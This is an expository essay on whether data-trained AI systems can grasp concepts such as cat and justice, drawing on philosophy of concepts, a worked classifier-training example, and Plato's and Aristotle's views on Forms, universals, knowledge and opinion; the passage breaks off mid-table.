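# Whether AI systems trained on data can grasp concepts such as justice or cat

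## Concepts, abstraction and learning from data

A concept is a constituent of thought that lets a thinker treat many different things as instances of one kind or property. Someone with the concept of a cat can use it to think that the animal on the wall is a cat, that there are no cats in the house, or that cats cost less to keep than horses. Philosophers since Plato have argued about how anyone acquires concepts. The argument now extends to AI systems trained on data, whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights to fit examples, not from written rules. People disagree about whether such systems can learn general concepts from images, text and human judgements.

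Cat and justice are useful test cases because they are hard in different ways. When a person points at a cat, most onlookers will agree that it is one. Examples of justice, such as a fair division of an inheritance, a deserved prison sentence and a refund for a faulty kettle, have no shape, colour or sound in common, and people who know all the facts of a case may still disagree about whether the outcome was just.

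### Two senses of "abstract"

Calling justice abstract and cat not abstract is only half right, because the word has two meanings, which Langland-Hassan and Davis (2022) distinguish in *A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts*. In one sense, a concept is abstract to the extent that it covers diverse things. DOG and CAT (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) both cover animals of many shapes and colours. Each cat is a concrete animal, but CAT applies to both a Siamese and a three-legged stray. MAMMAL and ORGANISM cover even more diverse things. They are still not abstract in the other sense, that of being concepts of things that are hard to perceive, since anyone who sees a dog sees an organism.

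In the other sense, a concept is abstract if we cannot perceive what it is about. SEVEN is abstract in this sense because the number seven has no size or location. There is only one number seven, though, so the concept does not involve ignoring differences between instances.

Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, measured how closely generality and perceptibility are related in 13,518 English nouns. They took generality from each noun's place in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from generic to specific, and perceptibility from volunteers' ratings. The correlation was modest. Langland-Hassan and Davis quote coefficients of 0.26 to 0.35, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They also object that the volunteers' instructions mixed the two senses of "abstract", so the figures are probably weaker evidence about concepts than they seem, though the examples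 are enough to show the distinction without them.

CAT is abstract only in being general, while JUSTICE is abstract in both senses. A learner of CAT has to find what very different-looking animals share. Learning JUSTICE also requires finding what different cases share, but their appearance is no guide at all.

The contrast is less clear than it sounds. Langland-Hassan and Davis ask whether people literally see dogs, if they do not literally see generosity when they watch a generous act. Something that is not a dog could look exactly like one, so perhaps people only infer that a dog is there, and the same is true of cats. It seems safer to say that how something looks does much to settle whether it is a cat, but almost nothing to settle whether it is just.

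### What a concept is

Concepts differ from words, categories, images and properties. "City" and "metropolis" express a single concept, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (1998) points out, and animals without language may have concepts. As Bolognesi and her co-authors use the terms, the category of tables consists of all the tables in the world, while the concept is whatever psychological state makes a thought a thought about tables. To distinguish concepts from images, Margolis and Laurence's *The Ontology of Concepts* (2007) repeats the philosopher Georges Rey's example that the same picture of Paris can accompany thoughts of Paris or thoughts of France. Caston's *Concepts in Classical Greece* warns against the common habit of confusing concepts with universals, the properties that all instances share. Plato's Forms, such as Justice itself, belong with these properties.

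Philosophers still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, and having a concept means something different on each.

The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, internal symbols a little like words, from which the mind builds beliefs and desires. To have the concept CAT is to have a symbol that stands for cats and can combine with other symbols to form thoughts. The main argument for this view is based on how many different thoughts people can have. Margolis and Laurence use a calculation by the psychologist George Miller. If an average of ten words could fill each place in a 20-word sentence, a speaker can understand 10<sup>20</sup> such sentences, about a billion for every neuron in the brain. Nobody stores that many thoughts separately, so the mind presumably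 assembles them from a limited number of parts.

Other philosophers hold that a concept is an ability. CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them, and anyone or anything that can do this has the concept, regardless of the internal process. Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, argued that inner items do not explain this ability. If an image of a cat comes to mind, something must still make it stand for cats rather than for fur or pets, and any further inner item that interprets the image would itself need interpreting. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer also supports this view. It can make sense to say that the machine thinks it good to bring the queen out early, even when its programmers know that it contains no representation of that rule. The abilities view does little to explain how people can think so many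 new thoughts, which is a strength of its rival.

On the remaining view, concepts are meanings, understood as abstract objects that exist outside any particular mind. The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet a reader can believe that Orwell wrote *1984* and deny that Blair did, so the two names must differ in meaning. To have a concept is to grasp such a meaning. Critics reply that "grasp" is a metaphor, and that it is unclear how a mind could make contact with something that has no causes or effects. Christopher Peacocke defends the view and makes it more specific by proposing that each concept has a possession condition, which a thinker must satisfy to have the concept. Thinkers with different mental representations could then share one concept. Margolis and Laurence answer that representations can be shared too, since two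 people can have representations of the same type just as they can utter the same sentence.

The choice between these views affects how one would look for concepts in a machine. Someone who thinks concepts are representations will want to search the system for an internal state that stands for cats. Someone who thinks they are abilities will test what the system does, and a follower of Peacocke will want the possession condition stated before any testing starts. The views are not wholly exclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a theorist could, for instance, sort mental representations by the Fregean meanings they express.

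### Applying, possessing and knowing

People who argue about whether an AI system "grasps" justice often confuse three achievements. The first is applying the concept reliably, which means sorting cases correctly. The second is possessing the concept, which means being able to think thoughts that contain it. The third and most demanding is knowing what justice is, which means having an account that covers all the instances and nothing else, and explains why they are instances.

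Plato's dialogues give the classic examples of people who have a concept but cannot define it. In the *Laches*, Socrates asks his companions what bravery is. They expect an easy question, but every answer they try fails, and they end by agreeing that none of them knows, Socrates included. The orator Theopompus thought the exercise silly. He asked whether nobody had spoken of the good or the just before Plato, or whether those who did were making empty noises. Irwin, in *The Place of Concepts in Socratic Inquiry*, replies that Socrates never supposed they were. Socrates cannot define justice either, yet in the *Crito* he argues with a friend about whether it is just to break the law, which he could hardly do without the concept of justice.

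What is missing may be an analysis of the concept, a statement of the rules that competent speakers already follow. These rules are easy to state for "vixen" (a female fox) but hard to state for "knowledge". Irwin thinks that Socrates wants more than an analysis, and he compares the case to gold. People may start by using the word for a shiny yellow metal, then discover that some of what fits this description is iron pyrites, because whether something is gold depends on its inner constitution. Likewise, most of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* is about what justice really is, not about the concept. Irwin names Gregory Vlastos as an opponent of this reading of Socrates.

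Irwin himself also points out a limit to the comparison. There is no hidden fact about whether a given pan is a shallow saucepan or a deep frying pan. If justice is like saucepans in this way, there is less for either people or machines to know about it than Socrates hoped.

Applying a concept correctly is also different from possessing it. Irwin imagines a speaker who uses the word "funky" without knowing what it means and is occasionally right by luck. With more luck, or good enough cues, the speaker might be right nearly every time and still have no idea what the word means. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus gives the opposite case in his answer to Theopompus. He says that everybody had a notion of health before Hippocrates, but one doctor tells a patient to fast and another tells the same patient to eat. Both doctors have the concept, and at least one of them misapplies it. So neither a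 high score at sorting nor a mistake settles whether someone has a concept. The usual tests for possession are sorting, inferring and combining concepts into new thoughts.

Having a concept may also be a matter of degree. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that the all-or-nothing notion is too crude to explain how people learn, and proposes a graded measure based on information theory. If that is right, it is sometimes better to ask how much of a concept an AI system has than whether the system has it.

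### How a classifier and a language model learn

An image classifier is a program that assigns pictures to categories. It is trained on pictures that people have labeled, for example as "cat" or "not cat". The computer stores each picture as a list of numbers. The program multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the picture shows a cat. During training, the program compares this probability with the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and moves on to the next picture.

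Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through one such shift for a film review, and their figures serve equally well for a picture of a cat on a sofa. Suppose that the program has only two inputs: a measure of pointed-ear shapes, which is 3 for this picture, and a measure of sofa-like texture, which is 2. All weights start at 0, so the total is 0, which converts to a probability of 0.5. The label is "cat", which counts as 1. The rule for changing a weight is:

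new weight = old weight − learning rate × (output − label) × input

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for ears becomes 0 − 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) × 3 = 0.15. The same rule changes the weight for sofas to 0.10 and raises a constant that the program adds to every total from 0 to 0.05. For the same picture, the total is now 0.70 and the probability of "cat" is about 0.67, so the error has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.33.

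When a classifier learns from a picture of a cat on a sofa, training also increases the weight it gives to the sofa, because nothing in the arithmetic separates the two. Pictures of empty sofas labelled "not cat" are needed to reduce that weight. Without them in the training data, the classifier can score well while relying partly on sofas. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models can also get answers right for the wrong reasons, by exploiting patterns that merely happen to go with the correct answer.

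Real classifiers differ from the toy example mainly in scale. They stack many such units in layers. Training also shapes what the early layers pick out from the raw image, so nobody has to program in a detector for ears. With several layers, however, the method no longer guarantees the best possible weights.

A language model learns by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. Jurafsky and Martin again treat this as classification, with each possible next word as a category. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and training uses each error to adjust the weights by the same general method. According to Millière and Buckner, models often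 train on trillions of words from websites, books, articles and other sources. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked from better to worse.

The classifier is trained on pictures of cats and the labels people give them, and the language model on what people have written about cats, so neither has contact with the animals themselves. Justice has no equivalent of the picture. The data consist of people's judgments that things are just or unjust, their arguments about justice, their laws and, later in training, their preferences between answers.

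Many current systems combine these methods. One network may take in both images and text, and its developers may add reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a feature, a direction in a network's internal activity, that responds to trains, ferries and bridges whether they are described in text or shown in pictures.

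Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a language model's training that it only predicts tokens. This inference ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the model does. The training process therefore isn't enough to show that a model lacks concepts, and fluent output isn't enough to show that it has them.

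*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) treats as a core question whether language models possess concepts with the key properties of human ones. This question concerns only possession, and only one kind of system. An image classifier might apply CAT reliably without possessing it, and a language model might, like Socrates' companions, possess JUSTICE without knowing what justice is. Whether AI can grasp concepts therefore depends on what counts as grasping (applying, possessing or knowing), which concept is involved (CAT or JUSTICE), and what the system learns from (labelled images, text, or a mixture that includes human feedback and trial and error).

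## Plato's Forms, and whether there is one for cat as well as justice

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates repeatedly asks what some quality is, such as bravery, piety or justice. Scholars write this question as "What is F?", with F standing for the quality. He refutes every answer he is given, as he does with bravery in the *Laches*, but the answers fail in different ways.

When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro, who considers himself an expert on religion, answers with the example of what he is doing now, prosecuting his own father. Even if this is pious, his answer doesn't explain what makes other acts pious. Listing more examples doesn't solve the problem. In the *Meno*, a young aristocrat describes one virtue for men, another for women and more for children and slaves, and Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. Bees differ in size and beauty, he says,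 but not in being bees, and he wants to know what is the same in all the virtues.

Other answers are general but cover the wrong cases. The commander Laches says that a brave man stands his ground in battle. This is too narrow, because cavalry can fight bravely while retreating, and people can be brave when they are ill. He then tries "endurance", which is too broad, because some people endure things out of stupidity.

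A definition of piety could cover exactly the right cases and still fail. Euthyphro suggests that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates replies that the gods love pious acts because they are pious, so their love can't be what makes the acts pious. *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology*, an encyclopedia entry, infers from such failures that Socrates would accept an answer that names something present wherever there is piety, which makes each instance pious. A classifier that identifies cats partly by the presence of a sofa falls short in the same way, because a sofa doesn't make an animal a cat.

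### One thing over many instances

Socrates is looking for what scholars call a "one over many", a single thing that many acts or objects share. In Plato's early dialogues, this thing seems to be in the acts themselves. In his middle dialogues, such as the *Phaedo* and the *Republic*, it becomes a Form, which exists apart from them. According to Plato's student Aristotle, Socrates looked for universals in ethics, and Plato separated them from the things we perceive because those things are always changing and a definition has to be of something stable.

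In the *Phaedo*, Socrates asks a friend whether he has ever seen justice, beauty or goodness with his eyes, and the friend says he has not. Socrates later claims that anything beautiful, other than Beauty itself, is beautiful because it "partakes" of Beauty. A Form therefore explains why its instances are as they are, though Plato never says in detail how partaking works.

A Form never changes, whereas a just city can become unjust. It is also separate from its instances, which Fine (1980), in *The One Over Many*, takes to mean that Justice would exist even if no just person or act did. The intellect can grasp a Form but the senses cannot, which is why Plato thinks we can have knowledge of Forms but only opinion about what we see and hear. Finally, a Form is never the opposite of itself, so Beauty, for example, is in no way ugly.

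Ordinary things often have opposite qualities. *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* gives the example of Elsie the cow, who is large next to her calf but not next to Elmer the bull. Scholars call this the compresence of opposites. It is not a contradiction, because the comparisons differ, but someone trying to learn what largeness is by looking at Elsie would find her an equally good example of smallness.

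Moral qualities are slightly different because, as Fine points out, a single brave act need not be cowardly in any respect. The Spartan king Leonidas, for example, was simply brave when he made his last stand. But a description of the kind of act he performed, such as "standing firm in battle", fits some cowardly acts as well as brave ones. Similarly, "returning what one has borrowed" fits some unjust acts as well as just ones. So describing what an onlooker would see does not tell us what bravery or justice is.

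### Which general words have Forms

Plato's dialogues seem to give conflicting answers about whether there is a Form of cat. In Book X of the *Republic*, Socrates says that he and his friends usually assume one Form for each group of things to which they give the same name, and he uses beds and tables as examples. *The "One Over Many" Argument* describes this passage as probably the best example of the "one over many" principle in Plato. Cats share a name too, so by this rule they have a Form.

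Plato is much more hesitant in the *Parmenides* (1926 translation). The elderly philosopher Parmenides asks a very young Socrates which Forms he believes in. Socrates is sure about the just, the beautiful and the good, but he has often been troubled about man, fire and water, and can't decide. When Parmenides asks about hair, mud and dirt, Socrates says that they are exactly as they appear to us and that it would be absurd to believe in Forms of them. But he also worries that what is true of one thing may be true of all, and he says he runs away from the thought for fear of falling into nonsense. Parmenides tells him that he is still young and cares too much about what people think. Cat presumably belongs with man among the cases that Socrates can't decide.

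Perhaps the rule in the *Republic* posits fewer Forms than it seems to. In the *Statesman*, Plato warns against assuming that every word picks out a real kind. The Greeks called everyone who was not Greek a barbarian, but those peoples did not form a kind. In the *Cratylus*, on Fine's reading, a word only counts as a name if it refers to a real kind. If Plato uses "name" in the same way in the *Republic*, he is positing Forms only for real kinds. Fine reports an objection from Malcolm Schofield, another scholar of ancient philosophy, that nothing in the *Republic* passage hints at a special sense of "name". She answers that Socrates describes the procedure as his usual one, so we can look at how Plato uses it elsewhere. This is reasonable, though it relies heavily on one remark.

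The dispute partly depends on what Socrates wants to know when he asks what bravery is. If he is asking what the word means, then every meaningful word should have a Form, including "barbarian". Fine and Irwin both think he is asking what bravery really is, in which case a word that refers to no real property or kind has no Form.

Aristotle raised a similar difficulty about negative words. "Not-man" is true of horses, dogs and geometrical lines, which have nothing in common except that they are not men. A program that sorts pictures into "cat" and "not cat" likewise puts sofas, horses and thunderstorms under one label. Every picture left out of one group goes into the other, so the program applies "not cat" as accurately as "cat". Accurate sorting therefore does not show that a label stands for a real kind.

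Restricting Forms to real kinds rules out Forms for barbarian and not-cat, but still allows one for cat, since cats are a real kind if anything is. The restriction therefore doesn't explain why Socrates is sure there is a Form of justice but hesitates over one for man.

### Fingers, and what sight can settle

A better explanation comes from a passage about fingers in Book VII of Plato's *Republic* (1930 translation). Socrates is looking for studies that make people think, and he says that only some perceptions do this. His companion Glaucon assumes he means things seen from far away, or tricks of painting. Socrates corrects him and holds up his little, ring and middle fingers at close range.

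Each of the three fingers looks equally like a finger, whether it is in the middle or at the end, black or white, thick or thin. Most people never feel any need to ask what a finger is, because a finger never also looks like the opposite of a finger. But the ring finger is large beside the little finger and small beside the middle finger, so anyone who looks at all three sees large and small mixed together in one object. The same happens when we touch something that is both hard and soft. The mind is then at a loss and has to work out whether it is dealing with one thing or two. Once it decides that large and small are two things, it can ask what each is, and Socrates says that the distinction between the intelligible and the visible comes from this.

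Fine argues that Plato's complaint here is about explanation, not about people being bad at recognising large things. We are right to call a three-inch finger long and a three-inch mouse short. But we cannot explain the finger's length by pointing to the three inches, since the short mouse has them too.

On this test a cat is like a finger, because it is no less a cat when it stands next to a horse, whatever its colour or size. Justice is like largeness, but disputes about it are harder to settle. People who disagree about length can measure it, whereas Plato thinks there is no agreed procedure for settling disputes about justice. Plato therefore had a reason to treat cat and justice differently, since looking at cats seems to be enough to learn what a cat is, but looking at just acts is not enough to learn what justice is.

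But looking isn't really enough for fingers either. Fine says that to know what a finger is, we have to go beyond its surface to its inner structure and function. The same is true of cats. A genet has a spotted coat, a long tail and roughly the build of a cat, but belongs to a different family of animals. Looks are a good guide to which animals are cats, but they don't explain what makes an animal a cat.

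Plato may have come to think something like this. He mentions in several dialogues Forms, or something close to them, for ordinary kinds of thing, and Fine considers in each case whether Plato means the Form to exist apart from its instances.

| Dialogue | Kind | What Plato does with it | Separate, according to Fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meno* | Bee | Asks what all bees have in common | No |
| *Cratylus* | Shuttle (a weaver's tool) | Has the carpenter look to the Form, not to a broken shuttle, when making a new one | No |
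| *Republic*, Book X | Bed | Ranks the Form above wooden beds, and wooden beds above pictures of beds | Yes, but Plato gives no argument |
| *Timaeus* | Fire, living creature | Accepts the kinds of Form that Socrates doubted in the *Parmenides* | Yes |
| *Philebus* | Man, ox | Discusses each as a single unit | No |

In the *Timaeus*, Plato argues for a Form of fire on the grounds that every fire we see is mixed with its opposite, and so is also not fire. Fine thinks he was forcing fire into the pattern that had worked for largeness, when he could have said more simply that watching a fire does not tell anyone what fire is. This simpler argument can also be made for cats, but the argument from impurity cannot, since it is hard to see how a cat could be mixed with its opposite.

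Fine's account rests on the claim that ordinary things are defective because of the compresence of opposites. *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* casts doubt on this and favors Aristotle's explanation, that ordinary things are defective because they change and so offer nothing stable to define. If change is the problem, there is as much reason to believe in a Form of cat as in a Form of justice, since cats are born, grow old and die just as cities become unjust.

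The case for a Form of justice is therefore much stronger than the case for a Form of cat. Plato repeatedly asserts that there is a Form of justice, and it follows from either account of what is wrong with ordinary things. A Form of cat fits what he says about beds and living creatures, but his best-known argument for Forms does not require one.

### "Justice is just"

Plato also accepts statements such as "Justice is just" and "Beauty is beautiful", which scholars call self-predications. He seems to think that whatever makes other things just must itself be just, somewhat as a fire must be hot to heat a room. Scholars disagree about what these statements mean.

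Gregory Vlastos took Plato's statements that Justice is just and Beauty is beautiful at face value. On his reading, Justice is just in the way that Socrates is just, and Beauty is another beautiful thing, like Helen of Troy. John Malcolm defended a variant in which the Form has the quality perfectly and its instances only come close, as a drawn circle is never exactly circular. *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* objects that this defeats the purpose of having Forms. If Helen's beauty is imperfect, then either other people share that imperfect beauty, and there ought to be a Form of it, or every beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way and they have no beauty in common.

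Harold Cherniss and R. E. Allen read "Justice is just" as an identity, like "Eric Blair is George Orwell". On their reading, the Form of Justice is the same thing as what it is to be just, and it need not itself be a just thing. Alexander Nehamas, Alan Code and others instead take the sentence to mean that the Form has a certain essence, in a special sense of "is" that applies only to Forms. "Justice is just" is then a placeholder for a definition yet to be discovered, as "Heat is hot" would have been before the discovery that heat is the average energy of moving molecules. Later in the *Republic*, Plato proposes that justice is doing one's own work.

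The example of cats makes Vlastos's reading harder to accept. If the Form of cat were a cat in the ordinary way, it would be an animal with no body, no fur and no age. Either there is no Form of cat, or "is a cat" means something different when we say it of the Form.

### The Third Man

The reading matters because Plato himself raises an objection that appears to depend on it. In the *Parmenides*, Plato has the old philosopher suggest why Socrates believes in Forms: he looks at many large things, sees one character in all of them, and concludes that the large is one. Parmenides then asks what happens if Socrates looks at the large things and the Form together. Plato leaves some of the steps unstated, but scholars usually fill them in with these premises:

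1. Whenever several things are large, there is a Form of largeness, and they are large because they partake of it.
2. The Form of largeness is itself large.
3. No Form partakes of itself.
4. There is only one Form of largeness.

A mountain, a ship and an elephant are all large, so by premise 1 they partake of a Form of largeness, and by premise 2 that Form is large as well. That makes four large things, so by premise 1 there must be a Form that all four partake of. By premise 3 it can't be the Form we already have, so there are two Forms of largeness, which contradicts premise 4. The second Form is large too, so the same reasoning produces a third, and so on without end. The argument is called the "Third Man" because Aristotle discussed a version about men, in which the Form of man and the individual men need a third man to explain what they have in common.

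To avoid the regress, Socrates first suggests that Forms are only thoughts in our minds, which would make them much like concepts. Parmenides replies that a thought must be a thought of something, and that the Form would be that something, the one thing present in all the instances. He adds that if things partake of thoughts, then either everything thinks or there are thoughts that don't think. Socrates next suggests that Forms are patterns and that other things resemble them. But then the Form also resembles its instances. If things are alike because they partake of a common Form, the Form and its instances must partake of another Form, and the regress starts again.

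Modern readers have two better replies. If "Largeness is large" states an identity or an essence, the Form is not another large thing alongside the mountain, and premise 2 is false in the sense the argument needs. We can also restrict premise 1 to ordinary things. Fine notes that the regress can't begin unless the premise also covers groups that include Forms, and the *Phaedo* says only that beautiful things *other than* Beauty itself are beautiful by partaking. This restriction would look arbitrary if Beauty were beautiful in the same way as Helen, because we could ask why her beauty needs explaining and the Form's doesn't. So the second reply works best together with the first.

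Plato used a similar regress to support his theory. Anna Marmodoro discusses the "Third Bed" argument in Book X of the *Republic*, which is meant to prove that there is only one Form of bed. If there were two, there would be a further one whose character both of them had. In the *Parmenides*, Parmenides raises objections to the Forms but still says that someone who denies that they exist "won't know where to turn his thought". The Third Man argument is most damaging to the idea that a Form is a perfect specimen, because a perfect cat would be one more cat, and we would still have to ask what it shared with the others.

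### Aristotle's universals

Aristotle agreed with Plato that what many things share is different from any one of them. If being a man were the same thing as being Socrates, another man, Callias, could only be a man by being Socrates. But Aristotle denied that the shared thing exists separately, and Fine thinks he was right that the one-over-many argument does not prove separate existence. She compares the shared thing to a piece of wax, which need not be square or round, though it doesn't follow that it could exist with no shape. In the same way, the kind *cat* does not depend on any particular cat, but it may still depend on there being some cats.

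That is roughly Aristotle's view of all universals. In the *Categories* he says that if everyone were healthy, there would be health but no sickness. Fine adds the example of the goat-stag, a mythical mixture of goat and deer. We can define the word and have the concept, but there is no universal because there are no goat-stags. Likewise, a doctor who wants to know what health is has to study healthy bodies rather than the definition of the word.

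If Plato is right that Forms are separate from their instances, no collection of instances contains what the learner is looking for. Instances can at most prompt the mind towards a Form it has to reach in another way, which Plato's theory of recollection tries to explain. If Aristotle is right, every cat has in it what makes it a cat, so someone who has examined many cats has been looking in the right place. They still have to distinguish it from the other things cats have in common, such as living near people.

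An image classifier is in a slightly worse position, because a photograph records a cat's shape and colour but not its anatomy or ancestry. If anatomy and ancestry make it a cat, the universal is in the photographed animal and not in the data.

Aristotle's view helps less with justice. He can say that justice is present in just verdicts, but someone watching the trials still can't see which verdicts are just.

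## Knowledge and opinion in Plato, and the argument that AI has only opinion

Someone with good instincts or a good adviser may be right about which verdicts are just without seeing what makes them just. Plato calls this opinion (*doxa*), a judgement that may be true but that its holder can't explain or secure, and contrasts it with knowledge (*episteme*). One can argue that AI systems also have only opinion, and that the way they learn prevents them from ever having knowledge. Whether this is right depends on what opinion lacks, and Plato gives somewhat different answers in the *Meno*, the *Theaetetus* and the *Republic*.

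### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Socrates imagines two guides to Larissa, a city in northern Greece. One has walked the road, and the other has never been there but has a true opinion about which road leads there. Both get their companions to Larissa, and Socrates concludes that true opinion is as good a guide to action as knowledge.

Meno wonders why anyone should then value knowledge more than right opinion. He first suggests that a person with knowledge always succeeds, while a person with right opinion only sometimes does. Socrates replies that someone with a true opinion is right for as long as he holds it. So we can't tell the two guides apart by checking whether they arrive. For the same reason, we can't tell whether an AI system has knowledge or only true opinion just by counting its correct answers.

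Socrates thinks knowledge differs from true opinion in that it lasts. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move and would run away unless their owners tied them up. True opinions do a lot of good while we hold them, but we lose them unless we tie them down by reasoning about the cause, which turns them into lasting knowledge. Socrates says this tying down is recollection, the recovery of what the soul already knew. He seldom claims to know anything, but he does claim to know that knowledge and true opinion are different.

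"Cause" is a narrow translation of the Greek word *aitia*. Wolfsdorf explains in *Plato's Epistemology* that an *aitia* is whatever is responsible for something being the way it is, which may be a logical reason or a purpose. The translation in Haslanger's class handout, *Text Analysis Presentation*, is closer, with "an account of the reason why".

Wolfsdorf also distinguishes explaining a belief from justifying it. The oracle at Delphi declared that Socrates was the wisest of the Greeks. If the oracle was reliable, Socrates had a good reason to believe this, but he was baffled about why it was true. Someone who accepts a correct answer from a reliable chatbot may be in the same position. In the *Meno*, knowledge requires the explanation, though in a subject like geometry a good explanation is also a justification.

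The example of the road doesn't fit this very well, because the first guide has made a journey that the second hasn't, and neither has explained anything. Nobody can go and look at justice, however, so only the reason why could tie down an opinion about it.

### The jury and the meaning of "account"

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), the young mathematician Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates answers with an example from the law courts. A speaker has a few minutes to persuade jurors about a robbery that none of them saw. If he succeeds, and what he says is true, the jurors have a true opinion and reach the correct verdict. But they don't know what happened, because only someone who saw the robbery could know that.

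The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* points out that Socrates seems to give two incompatible explanations of why the jurors lack knowledge. The first is that nobody could teach them the truth in the time the water clock allows. The second is that they rely on hearsay, which more time wouldn't fix.

Theaetetus then remembers hearing that knowledge is true opinion with an account (*logos*). He and Socrates try three meanings of "account":

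- **Putting the opinion into words.** This is too easy, since almost anyone who has an opinion can state it.
- **Listing a thing's elements.** A child may write the letters of "Theaetetus" in the right order and still begin "Theodorus" with the wrong letter, although both names start with the same syllable. The child has a correct list but doesn't understand how letters make syllables.
- **Giving a mark that distinguishes the thing from everything else.** Socrates' example is that the sun is the brightest body that moves around the earth. But an opinion must already pick out the sun to be about the sun at all, so the mark adds nothing. If we say that the person must *know* the mark, we have used knowledge to define knowledge.

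The dialogue ends without a definition of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that Plato never tests the version he defends elsewhere, in which the account explains why the opinion is true. It would be odd for him to give up this version without mentioning it.

Still, the circularity is a problem for this version too. As Wolfsdorf says, the *Meno* doesn't address whether the person *knows* the explanation or only has an opinion about it. When a language model explains why a verdict is just, it produces the explanation the same way it produced the verdict. If the verdict was only opinion, more text of the same sort doesn't obviously turn it into knowledge.

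### The lovers of sights

Book V of the *Republic* contains a more ambitious argument. Plato describes people who run from festival to festival so as not to miss a single chorus. They love beautiful sounds and colours, but they won't hear of a single thing, Beauty itself, that all beautiful things share. Socrates tells Glaucon that such people are dreaming, because a dreamer mistakes a likeness for the thing it resembles. He then offers an argument meant to persuade the lovers of sights themselves, who don't believe in Forms:

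1. Anyone who knows, knows something that *is*. Nobody can know what in no way is.
2. If something both is and is not, it lies between these extremes, and our grasp of it must lie between knowledge and ignorance.
3. Knowledge and opinion are different powers, because opinion can be mistaken and knowledge can't.
4. Different powers deal with different things, so opinion doesn't deal with what knowledge deals with.
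5. Opinion doesn't deal with nothing either, since anyone who has an opinion has an opinion about something. It must therefore deal with what both is and is not.
6. Each of the many beautiful things will also appear ugly, each just thing unjust, and each double a half.
7. The many beautiful and just things are therefore matters of opinion. People who see only these have opinions about everything, but they don't know any of the things they have opinions about.

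The fourth step is the weakest. Socrates says that he tells powers apart by what they deal with and by what they do, and he assumes that powers that differ in one way also differ in the other. This is true of sight and hearing, since sight deals with colours and hearing with sounds. But some powers do different things to the same object, as an oven and a freezer can to the same loaf.

According to Glaucon, the lovers of sights would accept the sixth step without argument. Wolfsdorf suggests that Plato can be brief here because Socrates argues for the step elsewhere. In Book I, for example, an old man named Cephalus thinks that justice is returning what one has borrowed. Socrates asks about someone who borrows weapons from a friend who then goes mad. Returning the weapons would be unjust, so returning borrowed things is not purely just.

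Socrates also places ordinary people's many conventions about beauty and other such things in the same region between being and not being. This bears directly on language models, because on this view someone who collected everything the public has ever said about justice would have no more knowledge of it than someone who had watched a great many trials.

### Do knowledge and opinion have different objects?

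The argument's conclusion depends on the meaning of "is", because the Greek verb can mean to exist, to be a certain way (beautiful, for instance) or to be true. On the traditional reading, which *An Argument Against Sight-Lovers* (2007) calls a "two worlds" theory, we can know only Forms and have opinions only about things we perceive. We would then be able neither to know that a particular verdict is just nor to have a mere opinion about Justice itself.

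The two-worlds reading is hard to square with much of what Plato wrote. As *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* notes, the characters in Book I of the *Republic* seem to have plenty of false beliefs about justice. In Book VI, one of them presses Socrates to give his opinion of the good even if he lacks knowledge of it. The jury example implies that an eyewitness can know about a particular robbery. In the *Meno*, a true opinion becomes knowledge when someone ties it down, so opinion and knowledge must be able to concern the same thing. *Gail Fine on Knowledge and Belief in Republic 5-7* says that the two-worlds reading amounts to a rejection of the *Meno*.

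Gail Fine therefore takes "is" to mean "is true". On her reading, we can know only truths, but our opinions can be true or false. One person can then know that a verdict is just while another only thinks so. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2004), Fine also holds that for Plato our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If so, the threat of circularity in the *Theaetetus* is less serious, because explanations can support one another.

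Wolfsdorf objects that no opinion is both true and false, and that there is nothing between truth and falsity for opinion to deal with. Socrates also explains "is and is not" with examples of things that are both beautiful and ugly, not statements that may be true or false. This seems a strong objection to Fine's reading. The two-worlds reading also has defenders. *Plato's "Two Worlds" Epistemology* argues that scholars resist it mainly because they assume Plato meant by knowledge and belief what we mean by them.

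Wolfsdorf's own proposal, perhaps the most plausible, is that "knowledge" in this passage means a field of knowledge, such as medicine. Medicine isn't about any one patient, but it lets a doctor judge that a patient has leukaemia and explain the judgement. A neighbour without medical training could make the same judgement, but only as an opinion. Similarly, knowledge is of Forms, but someone who knows what justice is can judge with knowledge whether to return these weapons to this man. One drawback is that "opinion" would also have to mean a body of information, and Wolfsdorf admits that he knows of no such use of the word in English or Greek.

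### The divided line and the cave

In Books VI and VII, Plato ranks kinds of cognition more finely. He imagines a line in four parts:

| Kind of cognition | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Shadows, reflections and other copies | A cat's reflection in a pond |
| Confidence | Physical things | The cat |
| Thought | Mathematical objects, on most readings | The square in a geometrical proof |
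| Intelligence | Forms | Justice itself |

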